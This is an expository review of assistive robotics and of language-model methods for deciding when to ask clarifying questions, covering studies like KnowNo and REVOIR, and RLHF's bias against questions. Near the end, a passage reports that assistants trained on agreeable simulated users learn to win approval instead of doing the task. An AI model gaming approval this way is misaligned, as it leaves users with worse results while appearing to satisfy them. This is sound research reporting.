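Ten people who work with robots can't show what someone who needs an assistive arm would prefer, and much of the research has this weakness. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviewed 87 papers on robots meant to help disabled or older people move around, eat, dress and handle objects. Half of the papers had no participants with disabilities, and most evaluations of finished systems involved only people without disabilities. Some researchers simulated a disability with blindfolds or braces.

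The studies that did include disabled people found that participants often want to choose the robot's goal themselves. Users of feeding robots want to select the next bite, and users of guide robots want to set the destination. Some also want to decide when the fork approaches or which way to turn at a junction. Users want to be able to stop the robot at any time, even if it can detect its own failures. Other preferences vary with the person and the situation. Nanavati and colleagues conclude that no single level of autonomy is best, though most of the papers they reviewed tested only one.

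Dragan and Srinivasa cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred direct control to a more autonomous mode. Javdani and colleagues add that completion times in the two modes were indistinguishable, so the study doesn't show whether participants would still have preferred direct control if the autonomous mode had been much faster.

A robot has less reason to infer the goal when the user wants to choose it. Maintaining a belief over possible goals helps an assistant when the goal is hidden and hard to find out. Someone who wants to choose the next bite can specify it with little effort by naming it, pointing a laser at it or selecting it on a screen. Inference is still useful to people who can't speak clearly, and Nanavati and colleagues note that voice control can work badly in noisy rooms and at social meals. Even then, the program could offer its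 guess and let the user confirm it.

### Showing the user what the robot believes

Part of users' discomfort may come from not knowing what the robot has inferred. A robot hand moving forward between two tins could be heading for either, so the user has to keep steering in case the robot is wrong. Two studies from 2026 tried to show users what the robot had inferred.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) added visual and spoken feedback to VOSA, their camera-based assistance system. Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus used it to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. The robot showed or spoke either its single best guess of the user's goal or several candidates with confidence levels. Only this feedback varied, while the robot inferred the goal and shared control in the same way throughout.

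All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the robot's guess matched the user's goal, and made the guess switch less often. Because the inference method was the same, the improvement must have come from people steering differently once they knew what the robot had inferred. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing more of the robot's belief brought no measurable gain in coordination. Participants' preferences did differ, as the table shows.

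| Preferred interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance with no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Best guess, spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Candidates with confidence, spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Best guess, shown on a screen | 24% | 48% |
| Candidates with confidence, shown on a screen | 52% | 16% |

Most people liked to see the numbers in the simpler task, but one participant in the cluttered task "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Trust increased significantly only when the screen showed the best guess during sorting, with an average rating of 5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.56 without feedback.

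Users have to look away from the arm to see a screen. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the arm's movement to show the inferred goal. The program scores each movement by how close it brings the hand to the inferred object, plus its legibility multiplied by a weight λ. A movement is legible if someone who wanted that object would be much more likely to make it than someone who wanted any other. The hand may at first move slightly wide of the direct path to make clear that it is not heading for an adjacent object.

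In a simulation with two targets close together, the program paused halfway and 20 people had to say which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This rose to 96% with λ set to 5 and 99% with λ set to 10, though some people found the higher setting too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced their joystick effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10. The task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds on average instead of 9.9. The robot took over completely if the user let go of the joystick, so people could stop steering once they saw that it had inferred their goal.

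Here the robot accepts a small loss to inform the person, as the person does for the robot in the paperclip game. Javdani and colleagues' program would never do this, because it models the person as ignoring the robot. Liu and colleagues had to add the incentive by hand, through λ. In a full assistance game, the incentive could follow from the shared reward, as long as the model included a user who watches the arm and relaxes once the goal is clear.

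Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. The user would notice the error sooner but might find it harder to correct, because their share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. They also placed the targets to make ordinary assistance as ambiguous as possible, so the benefit would probably be smaller if the objects were further apart.

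### What people use at home

Goal inference is a minority approach even in research. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024, and only 22 used it, although the yearly number rose from one to seven. Forty-one of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, usually because they had no user study or only an informal demonstration. Among the studies with more than two, the median was 10 participants. The review covered three general robotics venues but not the main conference on human-robot interaction, which published both VOSA and the bubble game by Aronson and Short, so goal inference may be more common in the field than in this sample.

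Studies outside the laboratory are even rarer. Nanavati and colleagues cite seven in which people could freely use a robot in its intended setting, and they call for more.

Kinova's Jaco, a robot arm that attaches to a wheelchair, has gone furthest toward practical deployment. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues write in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) that many users have adopted it and that it gives them meaningful help every day, but they provide no figures. The user steers the arm directly, so it doesn't need a list of goals or a model of the user.

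Yang and colleagues tested a more automated robot for twelve days in the home of a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury. He wore fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm. The electrodes picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his hands, and a neural network translated the signals into commands for a wheeled robot with an arm. He used the robot for 11 tasks, including drinking, opening doors and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium.

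The robot could line itself up with an object, drive to another room and avoid collisions. It did not have to guess which object he wanted, because he named it aloud and a vision program looked for it in the camera image. Naming objects also let him ask for things the designers had never thought of, instead of limiting him to a fixed list of goals.

The program still had to handle uncertainty about his gestures, but not about his goals. It ignored any gesture that the network classified with less than 75% confidence, and moved the robot only when at least six of the last eleven readings agreed. Even so, the researchers had to retrain the network about twice a day as the sleeves shifted or their contact with his skin changed. They spent the first five days collecting data and adjusting the system, and the remaining seven on a standardised study. This was much closer to daily life than picking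 up cups in a laboratory, but no one could yet use the system without engineers.

Feeding robots also do not infer which goal the user has chosen. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil et al., 2026) describes WAFFLE, an addition to a commercial feeding robot called Obi. Obi moves the spoon along a fixed path to the user's mouth. WAFFLE uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and makes the spoon wait or advance accordingly. It infers only whether the user is ready for the next bite, which is a much simpler problem than inferring what they want to eat.

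Seventeen people tried the robot, two of whom had motor impairments. Of the 15 comments about how the robot responded, 11 described feeling in control, even though the users gave no commands. But one person said that the robot sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing, so they had to keep watching it. Some of the researchers who analysed the comments had also helped build the system.

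Shared control has had more commercial success elsewhere. Hagenow and colleagues name semi-autonomous driving and car assembly as areas where companies have begun to sell it. The basic forms don't have to infer a goal, because they help with something the person wants regardless of the goal. A powered lifting arm can carry the weight of a car door while a worker guides it into place, and the arm only has to respond to the worker's push. A lane-keeping system steers towards the middle of the lane whether the driver is going to work or to the airport.

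## Language models that decide when to ask

People who can say what they want still leave things out. Someone who asks for "a flight to London" probably also has a budget, a preferred departure time and a limit on how long they will wait between flights. An assistant has to guess these details or ask about them.

Language models can do three tasks that builders of assistance games used to do by hand: propose possible goals as sentences, predict how a person with each goal would answer a question, and score how well an outcome suits each goal. Several research groups have used existing models in this way without retraining them. Their methods range from giving the model a line of instructions to approximately solving an assistance game.

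### Telling the model to ask

The simplest method is to instruct the model to ask. A prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tells the model to ask users what they mean when their intent is unclear, rather than assume. This requires no list of goals and no probabilities, but the model has to detect on its own that something is missing.

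Without such an instruction, models often don't notice when a request lacks key details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which gather information and write a detailed answer, on such requests. Most often, the agents answered without noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, which did not reliably improve the answer.

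Explicitly telling a model to ask questions helps less than one might expect. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 43 planning tasks and told them to ask questions before submitting a plan. In one task, the model had to schedule rides for two vehicles, and a simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the records. Vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best plan. Vehicle 2 had a 10:40 deadline that sounded just as important but made no difference. An exact solver determined which facts changed the best plan.

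When the models had all the facts from the start, 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% of their first plans when they had to ask. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't. On a group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but was poor at picking the ones that would change its plan, and it learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

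### Asking below a confidence threshold

A builder can instead have the model state how confident it is in its best option, and make it ask whenever its confidence is below a threshold. The kitchen assistant should make tea without asking once its belief in tea exceeds 14/15, or about 0.93. But this threshold depends on the rewards. If the person is on the phone and a question loses 4 points instead of 1, the threshold falls to 11/15, or about 0.73. If the wrong drink could cause an allergic reaction and loses 50 points instead of 5, the threshold rises to 59/60, or about 0.98.

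Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, found the same problem when a model had to identify animals and diseases by asking yes-or-no questions. A threshold of 0.9 worked best when the penalty was 0.01 points per question, and 0.5 was better when the penalty was 0.10. A builder would have to retune the threshold for each task and penalty.

Another measure of confidence is how often a model gives the same answer when run several times. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, ran a model 20 times with different examples in its prompt and counted how often it chose each option. This worked well at some settings but took 20 times as much computation. In some cases, the model never chose the correct option in 20 runs, so that option's estimated probability was zero.

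### Robots with calibrated options

Ren and colleagues' main method, KnowNo, doesn't assume that the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives its confidence in each of the five.

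KnowNo corrects these numbers with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known error rate. The builder collects about 400 example situations, labels the correct option in each, and records how much confidence the model had in it. To succeed in 85% of new situations, the program finds the level of confidence that the correct option reached in roughly 85% of the examples. (The actual level is a little stricter, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.)

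Suppose that level is 0.2. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, it keeps both and asks the person to choose. If they score 0.90 and 0.04, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot was right in 62% of trials. A simpler method, which added up the model's uncorrected confidences, needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate as KnowNo. KnowNo's guarantee also held for a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, but the robot then had to ask for help in 86% of trials.

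The guarantee requires new situations to resemble the examples and people to answer faithfully. It also limits only how often the robot is wrong, not how much its mistakes matter. With the level at 0.2, a kitchen assistant that gives tea a probability of 0.82 and coffee 0.18 would drop coffee and make tea without asking. It would do so whether the wrong drink lost 5 points or 50, unless the builder had set a separate success target for dangerous tasks.

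### Choosing an informative question

A longer conversation also requires a choice of what to ask. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses the question with the highest expected information gain about the user's goal:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the goal were known

The second term matters because an unpredictable answer can be useless. Suppose a program is trying to learn someone's taste in films and asks whether they like chocolate ice cream. If half of people do, the answer has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the person's taste in films would not reduce that uncertainty, so the gain is zero. Some earlier methods left out the second term on the assumption that a person's goal fully determines their answers.

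Even the full formula does not account for how the assistant will use the answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful, even if both answers are equally uncertain.

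### Finding goals in the conversation

All these calculations need a list of possible goals and a model of how people with each goal behave. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, 2024) uses a language model to predict that behavior. The language model role-plays people with different goals, and the probability that each would say what the user said is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* extended this work to an "open-universe" assistance game. The person has a changing collection of goals, rather than one fixed goal from a known set as in the standard game. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question.

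The accompanying method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose new sets of goals after each exchange, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs and picks the more likely one. Each win adds two points for a set, each loss adds two points against it, and the program ranks the sets by their share of wins.

These shares are not probabilities that a set is correct. If A beats both B and C, and B beats C, the shares are 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5. They would be the same whether A were slightly more likely than B or a thousand times more likely. An assistant can use them to choose which goals to pursue, but not to calculate whether a question is worth asking.

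The ranking worked very well when the correct answer was on the list. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, each with 20 candidates, pairwise comparison was right every time, while asking the model directly was right about 60% of the time. But better ranking can't help if the correct goal is missing from the list. When a model had to generate the candidates, with no guarantee that the correct one would be among them, the accuracy of pairwise comparison fell to 33%, below the 37% scored by a model that simply answered the question.

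GOOD was also tested on shopping, household and coding tasks. In each, at least one version of it matched or beat a model that just read the whole conversation, while using moderately more computation. However, language models played the users and scored most of the results. GOOD did much better on "interpretability" partly because the scoring penalised systems that didn't display their goals.

### Putting a value on the answer

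To decide whether to ask at all, an assistant can estimate the value of information. Dong and colleagues did this with a language model's own estimates. The model states a probability for each possible goal, and the program finds the best action given those probabilities. For each candidate question, the model then predicts the possible answers and restates its probabilities as if it had received each one. The program uses these to compute

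net value of a question = expected reward after the answer − expected reward now − penalty for asking

and asks the best question if its net value is positive. No threshold is needed, because the rewards and the penalty already determine when to stop.

In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the game of animals and diseases, in which a correct animal is worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers tuned them separately for each penalty.

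| Penalty per question | Best alternative | Its reward | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The method did better than never asking when the penalty for each question was small, but worse when it was large. With accurate estimates, it would on average do at least as well as never asking, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The loss in the last row therefore suggests that it overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where each correct answer was worth ten times as much.

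They also gave the program a fixed set of actions and questions to choose from. A general assistant has to write its own.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, came closer to a full assistance game with a method called REVOIR. It starts from what they call a *conversational assistance game*:

⟨S, {A_user, A_agent}, T, Θ, R, P₀⟩

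The state S includes the conversation so far and the state of the outside world. The user's and the assistant's actions include messages, which can be requests, questions, answers, proposed solutions, corrections or a signal to end the conversation. The possible goals in Θ, which the paper calls intents, are written in ordinary language. The shared reward R depends on how well the final result suits the user's intent, with penalties for the effort of reading, writing and dealing with a wrong action.

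The user speaks first and the two then take turns. In one version of the game, the assistant's first attempt at the task ends the conversation. In the other, the user can either accept the attempt or correct it. As in earlier work, fixing a model of the user turns the game into an assistance POMDP. Exact solvers can't handle goals and messages in natural language, so REVOIR approximates the solution. When the task is to answer an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

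1. A language model proposes five possible intents.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program divides by the total to get weights. Scores of 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 give weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.
3. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. The weighted average, minus any penalty, is the immediate reward for acting.
4. The model writes five questions. For each one, it imagines the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. That makes 25 imagined exchanges.
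5. The program asks the best question if its value, after penalties, is higher than the value of acting now. Otherwise it gives the answer.

Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Above the limit, the penalty rises steadily.

When the user can make corrections, the value of acting also includes the chance to try again. As in the earlier kitchen case, suppose a wrong drink can be swapped at a total loss of 2 points. If the assistant's belief in tea is 0.82, then

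value of making tea = 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × 8 ≈ 9.6

while asking is worth 9, so the assistant should make tea. In general, if a mistake loses k points, acting is better when (1 − p) × k is less than 1, the penalty for a question. With k = 2, tea only has to be more likely than coffee. With k = 15, the full loss from an uncorrected mistake, the threshold is the familiar 0.93.

### Results on questions and breakfasts

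The first test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a 1947 film remade in 1994. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, and the two methods with word limits used the lowest setting.

| Method | Questions when the first answer is final | Answer score | Questions plus corrections when users can correct | Answer score |
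|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Writes out its reasoning, then asks or answers | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Asks until the weights are concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Chooses by information gain | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |

With this model, REVOIR mainly reduced the number of questions, and its answers were about as good as those the model gave when it just wrote out its reasoning. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers were also better when users could not correct the first one. Letting users correct its answers roughly halved the number of questions REVOIR asked, as the kitchen calculation would predict, while the other methods in the table that asked questions asked more.

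The second test was a household-planning benchmark called ADAPT. An assistant in a text-based simulation had to prepare breakfast for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the assistant satisfied.

| Assistant | People seen before | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
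| Writes out its reasoning, then asks or acts | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR, weights on whole sets of preferences | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, a probability for each preference | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, with example profiles | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

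The best version satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The example profiles in REVOIR's prompt were the true preferences of the people in the "seen before" column, so its result for new people is a better guide to how it would do with a stranger.

REVOIR's score depended heavily on how it represented its belief about preferences. With weights on six complete sets of preferences and no examples, it did no better than a model that wrote out its reasoning. Keeping a separate probability for each of about 16 preferences raised its score by about 16 points. Sixteen yes-or-no preferences can combine into 65,536 different sets, so six sets leave out nearly all of them. AssistanceZero similarly handled its enormous number of possible houses by keeping separate probabilities for each block.

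### Whether the weights are probabilities

All the later methods depend on numbers that a language model produces when prompted. A value-of-information calculation is only as reliable as those numbers, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that recent reasoning models generally give probabilities that obey the basic rules within a single conversation. But when the models had to update their beliefs without writing out any reasoning, their answers drifted far from the correct Bayesian result after only a few observations. Letting them reason helped substantially in a game of 20 questions, where one model, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 observations. The remaining errors came more from arithmetic than from misunderstanding Bayes' rule.

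*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely. But long conversations are still a problem. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated roughly correctly at first, but their updates became smaller and less accurate as the interaction went on. An assistant with this fault would give too little weight to a correction made late in a conversation.

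REVOIR uses scores from 0 to 10 instead of the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, because those probabilities can change with typos or sentence length. With two intents and whole-number scores, however, the highest belief short of certainty is 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91. The kitchen assistant should stop asking at 0.93, so it could reach that point only by giving coffee a score of zero. Fractional scores would avoid this, as long as the model can distinguish 0.5 from 1.

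A builder can avoid some of these problems by doing the arithmetic in ordinary code and using the model only to judge how likely each reply would be under each goal. But recalibrating those judgements as KnowNo does requires examples with known answers.

### Intents that nobody proposed

REVOIR assigns weights to five possible intents, and the weights add up to one even if the user's real intent isn't on the list. The same problem made the kitchen assistant certain of coffee when the person wanted cocoa. REVOIR proposes a new list after every message, so a surprising reply can bring in the missing intent. But it may never ask the question that would produce that reply, because it calculates a question's value by imagining how users with the listed intents would answer. If all five intents involve tea or coffee, REVOIR will see little value in asking "Would you like something else?"

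KnowNo's "not listed here" option is a partial remedy. It gives the robot a reason to ask, and the calibration examples show how much confidence the option deserves. The robot still doesn't know what the person wants, but the person can explain when it asks.

### Looking one step ahead

REVOIR assumes that the assistant will act after the next answer. This keeps the calculation manageable but undervalues questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose someone wants tea or coffee, with or without milk, and all four drinks are equally likely. The right drink is worth 10, a wrong one loses 10, each question loses 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. One question, about either the type of drink or the milk, leaves two equally likely options, so asking it and then choosing a drink has an expected value of −1. REVOIR would therefore do nothing, although asking both questions would identify the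 right drink and give a total of 8.

Guessing immediately has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so the assistant is better off doing nothing. If it asks "tea or coffee?", two drinks are still possible and a guess is worth 0, the same as doing nothing. An assistant that looks only one step ahead therefore calculates that the question would lose a point and never asks it, even though asking about both the drink and the milk would earn 10 − 2 = 8.

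A language model can avoid this problem by asking both questions in one message, but that is harder when the second question depends on the first answer. In the breakfast test, REVOIR stopped after about two questions even though each had a penalty of only 0.0005, and it still performed well below the assistant that knew the preferences. Looking further ahead might have helped, but REVOIR could also have stopped early because its estimates were inaccurate.

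REVOIR also had to ask all its breakfast questions before starting to cook. A person making breakfast for a guest might open the fridge, find two kinds of milk and only then ask which one to use.

### More reasoning and fewer questions

Reasoning for longer does not seem to help a model work out when to ask a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with instructions that let it ask or answer. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and the quality of its answers did not rise steadily. They found similar trends with other reasoning models, and concluded that the extra reasoning went into composing an answer rather than considering whether to ask. Consistent with this, the study that supplied the instruction to ask when unclear found that rewarding *efficient* reasoning made models better at holding back on underspecified tasks.

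Other evidence goes against this. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high increased the share of ambiguities it caught from 37% to 47%. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that models trained to reason tended to ask more questions than older ones. For example, DeepSeek-R1 8B asked 354 and Llama 2 13B asked 276. But Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained to reason, asked 383, so model size or age may explain part of the difference.

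Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A search agent keeps finding several people or places that fit the request, and more reasoning helps it notice the conflict. When someone asks who played Santa, the model sees no such conflict and can easily give a confident answer about the 1947 film. Noticing an ambiguity is also a separate skill from judging whether it is worth a question, and extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve that judgment.

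### Simulated users and model judges

In the ambiguous-question test, GPT-4o-mini both played the user and scored the answers. REVOIR ran on other models, but it decided whether to ask or answer by scoring its draft answers with instructions that closely resembled those GPT-4o-mini used to score the final answers. This may have given it an advantage over methods without those instructions.

The judge's scoring rules also didn't penalise length, so an answer that covered every interpretation did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite benefited from this. With more than minimal reasoning effort, it scored higher by answering at once than any method that asked questions. Its answer about Santa listed four film and television versions with the actor in each. People may prefer this for a film question, since reading four lines is hardly more trouble than answering a question, but an assistant that books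 flights can't act on every interpretation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user and the judge against the judgments of nine people from their university. People agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might have accepted some answers sooner. The judge agreed with people in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers.

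REVOIR also uses far more computation than a model that writes out its reasoning once. With Llama 3.1 8B, it processed 11,000 to 22,000 tokens, or word fragments, per question, compared with about 2,600. The researchers consider this minor compared with the user's time. That is reasonable for a long or expensive task but less so for a quick question, where the user also has to wait while the assistant simulates 25 exchanges.

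In one test, the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the assistant's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still gave the best answers when the first answer was final. But people also differ from simulated users in what they say when something goes wrong. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions of their planning tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated operator's. People often said only that the plan was wrong.

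The calculation that favours acting first depends on how much the assistant learns from a correction. When the only drinks are tea and coffee, "not that one" identifies the right drink. With twenty drinks it rules out only one, and a mistake that was supposed to lose 2 points could lose 2 more with every further wrong guess. REVOIR's simulated users instead explain what they meant in a sentence, which makes mistakes look easier to correct than they may be in practice.

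The study closest to a full trial with users is by Pranav M R and colleagues. In it, 76 people got better pictures with fewer questions, but the model they used had been trained to ask. Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR have so far worked only with simulated users.

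## What commercial assistants do with unclear requests

Companies that sell AI assistants have mostly taken a model that predicts text, trained it on examples of good answers, and then used RLHF, rather than building assistance games. More recently, they have added tools that let the assistant ask the user questions, along with written advice on when to use them.

### What RLHF rewards

In RLHF, raters read a conversation with two possible next replies and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give every reply a score, r, that predicts these choices. A common formula is

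P(rater prefers reply a to reply b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the two conversations a rater compares differ only in the assistant's last message.

| | RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| The person | rates replies from outside | acts in the same world as the assistant |
| What the person wants | one learned score stands in for it | a hidden goal, with a probability for each possibility |
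| What earns reward | usually the next reply | everything that happens until the task ends |

Suppose raters imagine that they have asked for a hot drink, and 60% of them want tea. They compare a reply that makes tea with one that asks which drink they want. Raters who want tea get 10 from having it at once and 9 from having it after a question, so they prefer the first reply. Raters who want coffee get −5 from the tea and 9 from having coffee after a question, so they prefer the second. Raters therefore choose tea in 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The assistant learns to make tea without asking, even though that is worth 4 on average and asking is worth 9.

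The raters in this example were honest and knew what they wanted. The error arises because a comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not by how much, so the coffee drinkers' large loss counts for no more than the tea drinkers' small gain. These raters also considered the drink that would follow the question. Someone who judged the question as a finished reply would probably like it even less.

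Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that rewarding assistants for individual replies that get high ratings discourages clarifying questions. Developers can work against this tendency. Anthropic, for example, reports that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But the developer then has to decide when the assistant should ask, whereas in an assistance game this follows from the reward.

### Why few researchers pursued the alternative

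In the retrospective, Chan blames the difficulty of applying assistance games to large models, but also describes how the problem changed. In the mid-2010s, the most impressive AI systems were game players such as AlphaGo, which could not predict what people would want. Researchers expected to infer a reward function from a large record of human behaviour and then train a system to maximise it. Assistance games were an attempt to fix that plan. GPT-2, an early language model, came out a month after Chan's paper on people who are still learning what they like. Within a few years, language models could imitate human writing well enough for developers to train them directly on ratings.

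The tools of the time were also weak. POMDP solvers kept an explicit belief about the hidden information and slowed down badly as that information grew, so Chan trained a neural network instead. Reviewers then asked what to conclude from such small experiments. Chan now thinks the paper's main point, that an assistant should model how people learn, was right but hard to build into a working algorithm. Chan knows of nobody in AI safety who has really built on it. This is one researcher's view of one line of work, but the field does seem small. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists five outputs.

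Rohin Shah, who helped show that assistance reduces to a POMDP, likes the framework but does not work on it, for a different reason. Training a neural network amounts to searching through a huge number of programs for one that scores well. An assistance game would have its intended effect only if the program found by this search itself kept track of uncertainty about what people want. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples, and many programs behave identically on those examples.

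Suppose two programs are trained in the kitchen. One estimates what the person wants and works out whether a question is worthwhile. The other asks whenever a request doesn't name a drink. If every training request either names the right drink or names none, both get perfect scores, so nobody could tell them apart by those scores. But if someone who has mentioned a milk allergy then says "tea, please", the first program might check about the milk, while the second adds milk without asking.

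Shah would favour assistance games more if advanced AI came from explicit planning, where a designer could write the uncertainty into the program. AssistanceZero partly meets this condition because it outputs a prediction of the house. Once trained, however, it did just as well when it followed its recommended moves without any search, and nothing in the design guarantees that those moves depend on the predicted house. Shah's objection matters most in situations unlike the training examples. A product that mainly handles familiar requests can do well with or without explicit planning.

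### Training on whole conversations

The kitchen raters went wrong partly because they could not express how much each reply mattered. A developer can instead let the conversation continue and score the result. Over many simulated conversations, asking first would score higher on average than making tea at once, so training would favour asking.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose to train language models this way. The actions would be messages, the state the conversation so far, and the goals a large collection of tasks described in ordinary language. One language model would play a user with one of these tasks, and another would read the finished conversation and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, some of the tests that define the goal could be hidden even from the simulated user.

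Other researchers already use most of these parts. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes recent work in which an assistant holds several conversations with a simulated user and a separate language model, the judge, scores each whole conversation. Developers often build the simulated user by training a model on the human side of real chats, along with a description of that person's goal. If the assistant isn't given this description and the judge scores the result against it, the setup is an assistance POMDP, whether or not the developers call it that, because the assistant is learning to respond to a fixed human model with a hidden goal.

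*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers have used simulated users to train assistants to ask clarifying questions, draw out information, work with people over many turns, and tutor. Most of these users are language models playing a role. The paper also studies how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant, much as Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in Minecraft.

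A bad simulated user can teach the wrong lesson. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with an assistant's mistakes, so the assistant can learn to win their approval instead of doing the task. Suppose that simulated coffee drinkers accept tea without complaint nine times out of ten, and that the score is the user's approval. Making tea then appears to satisfy 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of people, which gives it a value of

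0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−5) = 9.4

This is more than the 9 for asking, so the assistant stops asking, even though making tea is still worth only 4 to real people. The builders of telephone dialogue systems had run into the same problem more than a decade earlier. A judge who knows the hidden task would avoid this particular error. The paper's remedy is to also train the simulated user to behave more like a real one.

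### Helping without inferring a goal

Two of the five outputs in *Assistance games, assistive agents* come from researchers looking for ways to help people without inferring what they want. The more recent is *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Ellis, Myers and colleagues. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, it is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

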